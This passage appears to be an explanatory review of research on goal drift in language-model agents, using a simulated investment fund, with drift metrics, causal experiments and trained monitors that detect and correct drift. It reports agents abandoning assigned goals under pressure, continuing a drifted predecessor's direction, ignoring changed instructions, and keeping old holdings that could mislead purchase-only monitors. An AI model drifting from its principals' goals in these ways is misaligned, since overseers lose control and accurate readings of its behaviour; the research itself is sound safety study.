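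*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent is told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The shares fall into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is pursuing. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the group that matches its assigned goal in an ordinary run and 60% in a test, its drift score is 0.2.

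Some tests put the agent under pressure, for example with emails from investors who disagree with the fund's strategy. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Stronger wording that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In other tests, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to an end, notice when the fund had reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. Drift here means failing to switch when it should. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, although it kept a few of the old ones in the hardest tests.

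Most of the models were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones. A recogniser that scored only their purchases could conclude that they had switched goals, even though their portfolios still served the old one. As in Geib and Goldman's method, the evidence is the absence of expected actions, in this case sales.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main explanation. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless text, the agents increasingly failed to act on their goal as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

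Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer releases have since overtaken. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model stayed at practically zero drift over 30 steps. Their score reflects the whole portfolio at each step:

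0.5 − 0.5 × (right shares − wrong shares) / total budget

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The score can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

The same models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. When GPT-4o mini had taken the first 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test that also included a planned switch of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the new goal and bought the right shares, but kept the old shares too.

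Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 steps, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. In some of these runs, a recogniser would therefore have inferred the agent's goal more accurately from its past behaviour than from its current instructions.

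Behaviour alone may not reveal why an agent has drifted. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", where the goal has disappeared from the text the model is working with, from "binding drift", where the goal is still in the text but the model no longer links it to the right object. With either kind of drift, an agent told to update one of two similar files might edit the wrong one. Repeating the instruction could fix commitment drift but might not fix binding drift.

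Gradual drift is also harder to detect than a clear switch. Suppose that, after the long run towards A, each action favours B by only 1.2 to 1. The switching filter with g = 0.05 then takes nine actions to rate B as more likely than A, and its probability for B never rises much above 80%. A fixed-goal recogniser takes 77 actions after ten clear steps towards A. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language-model agents, where drift comes from actions that each look plausible. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent that monitors the first, detects drift and corrects it during the task.

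No standard test exists yet for monitors that detect changes in an agent's goals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that current testing lacks a criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are at an early stage. It also cites 2025 research by Rana and colleagues in which agents with high overall success rates could be slow to adapt when a user changed the objective mid-conversation.
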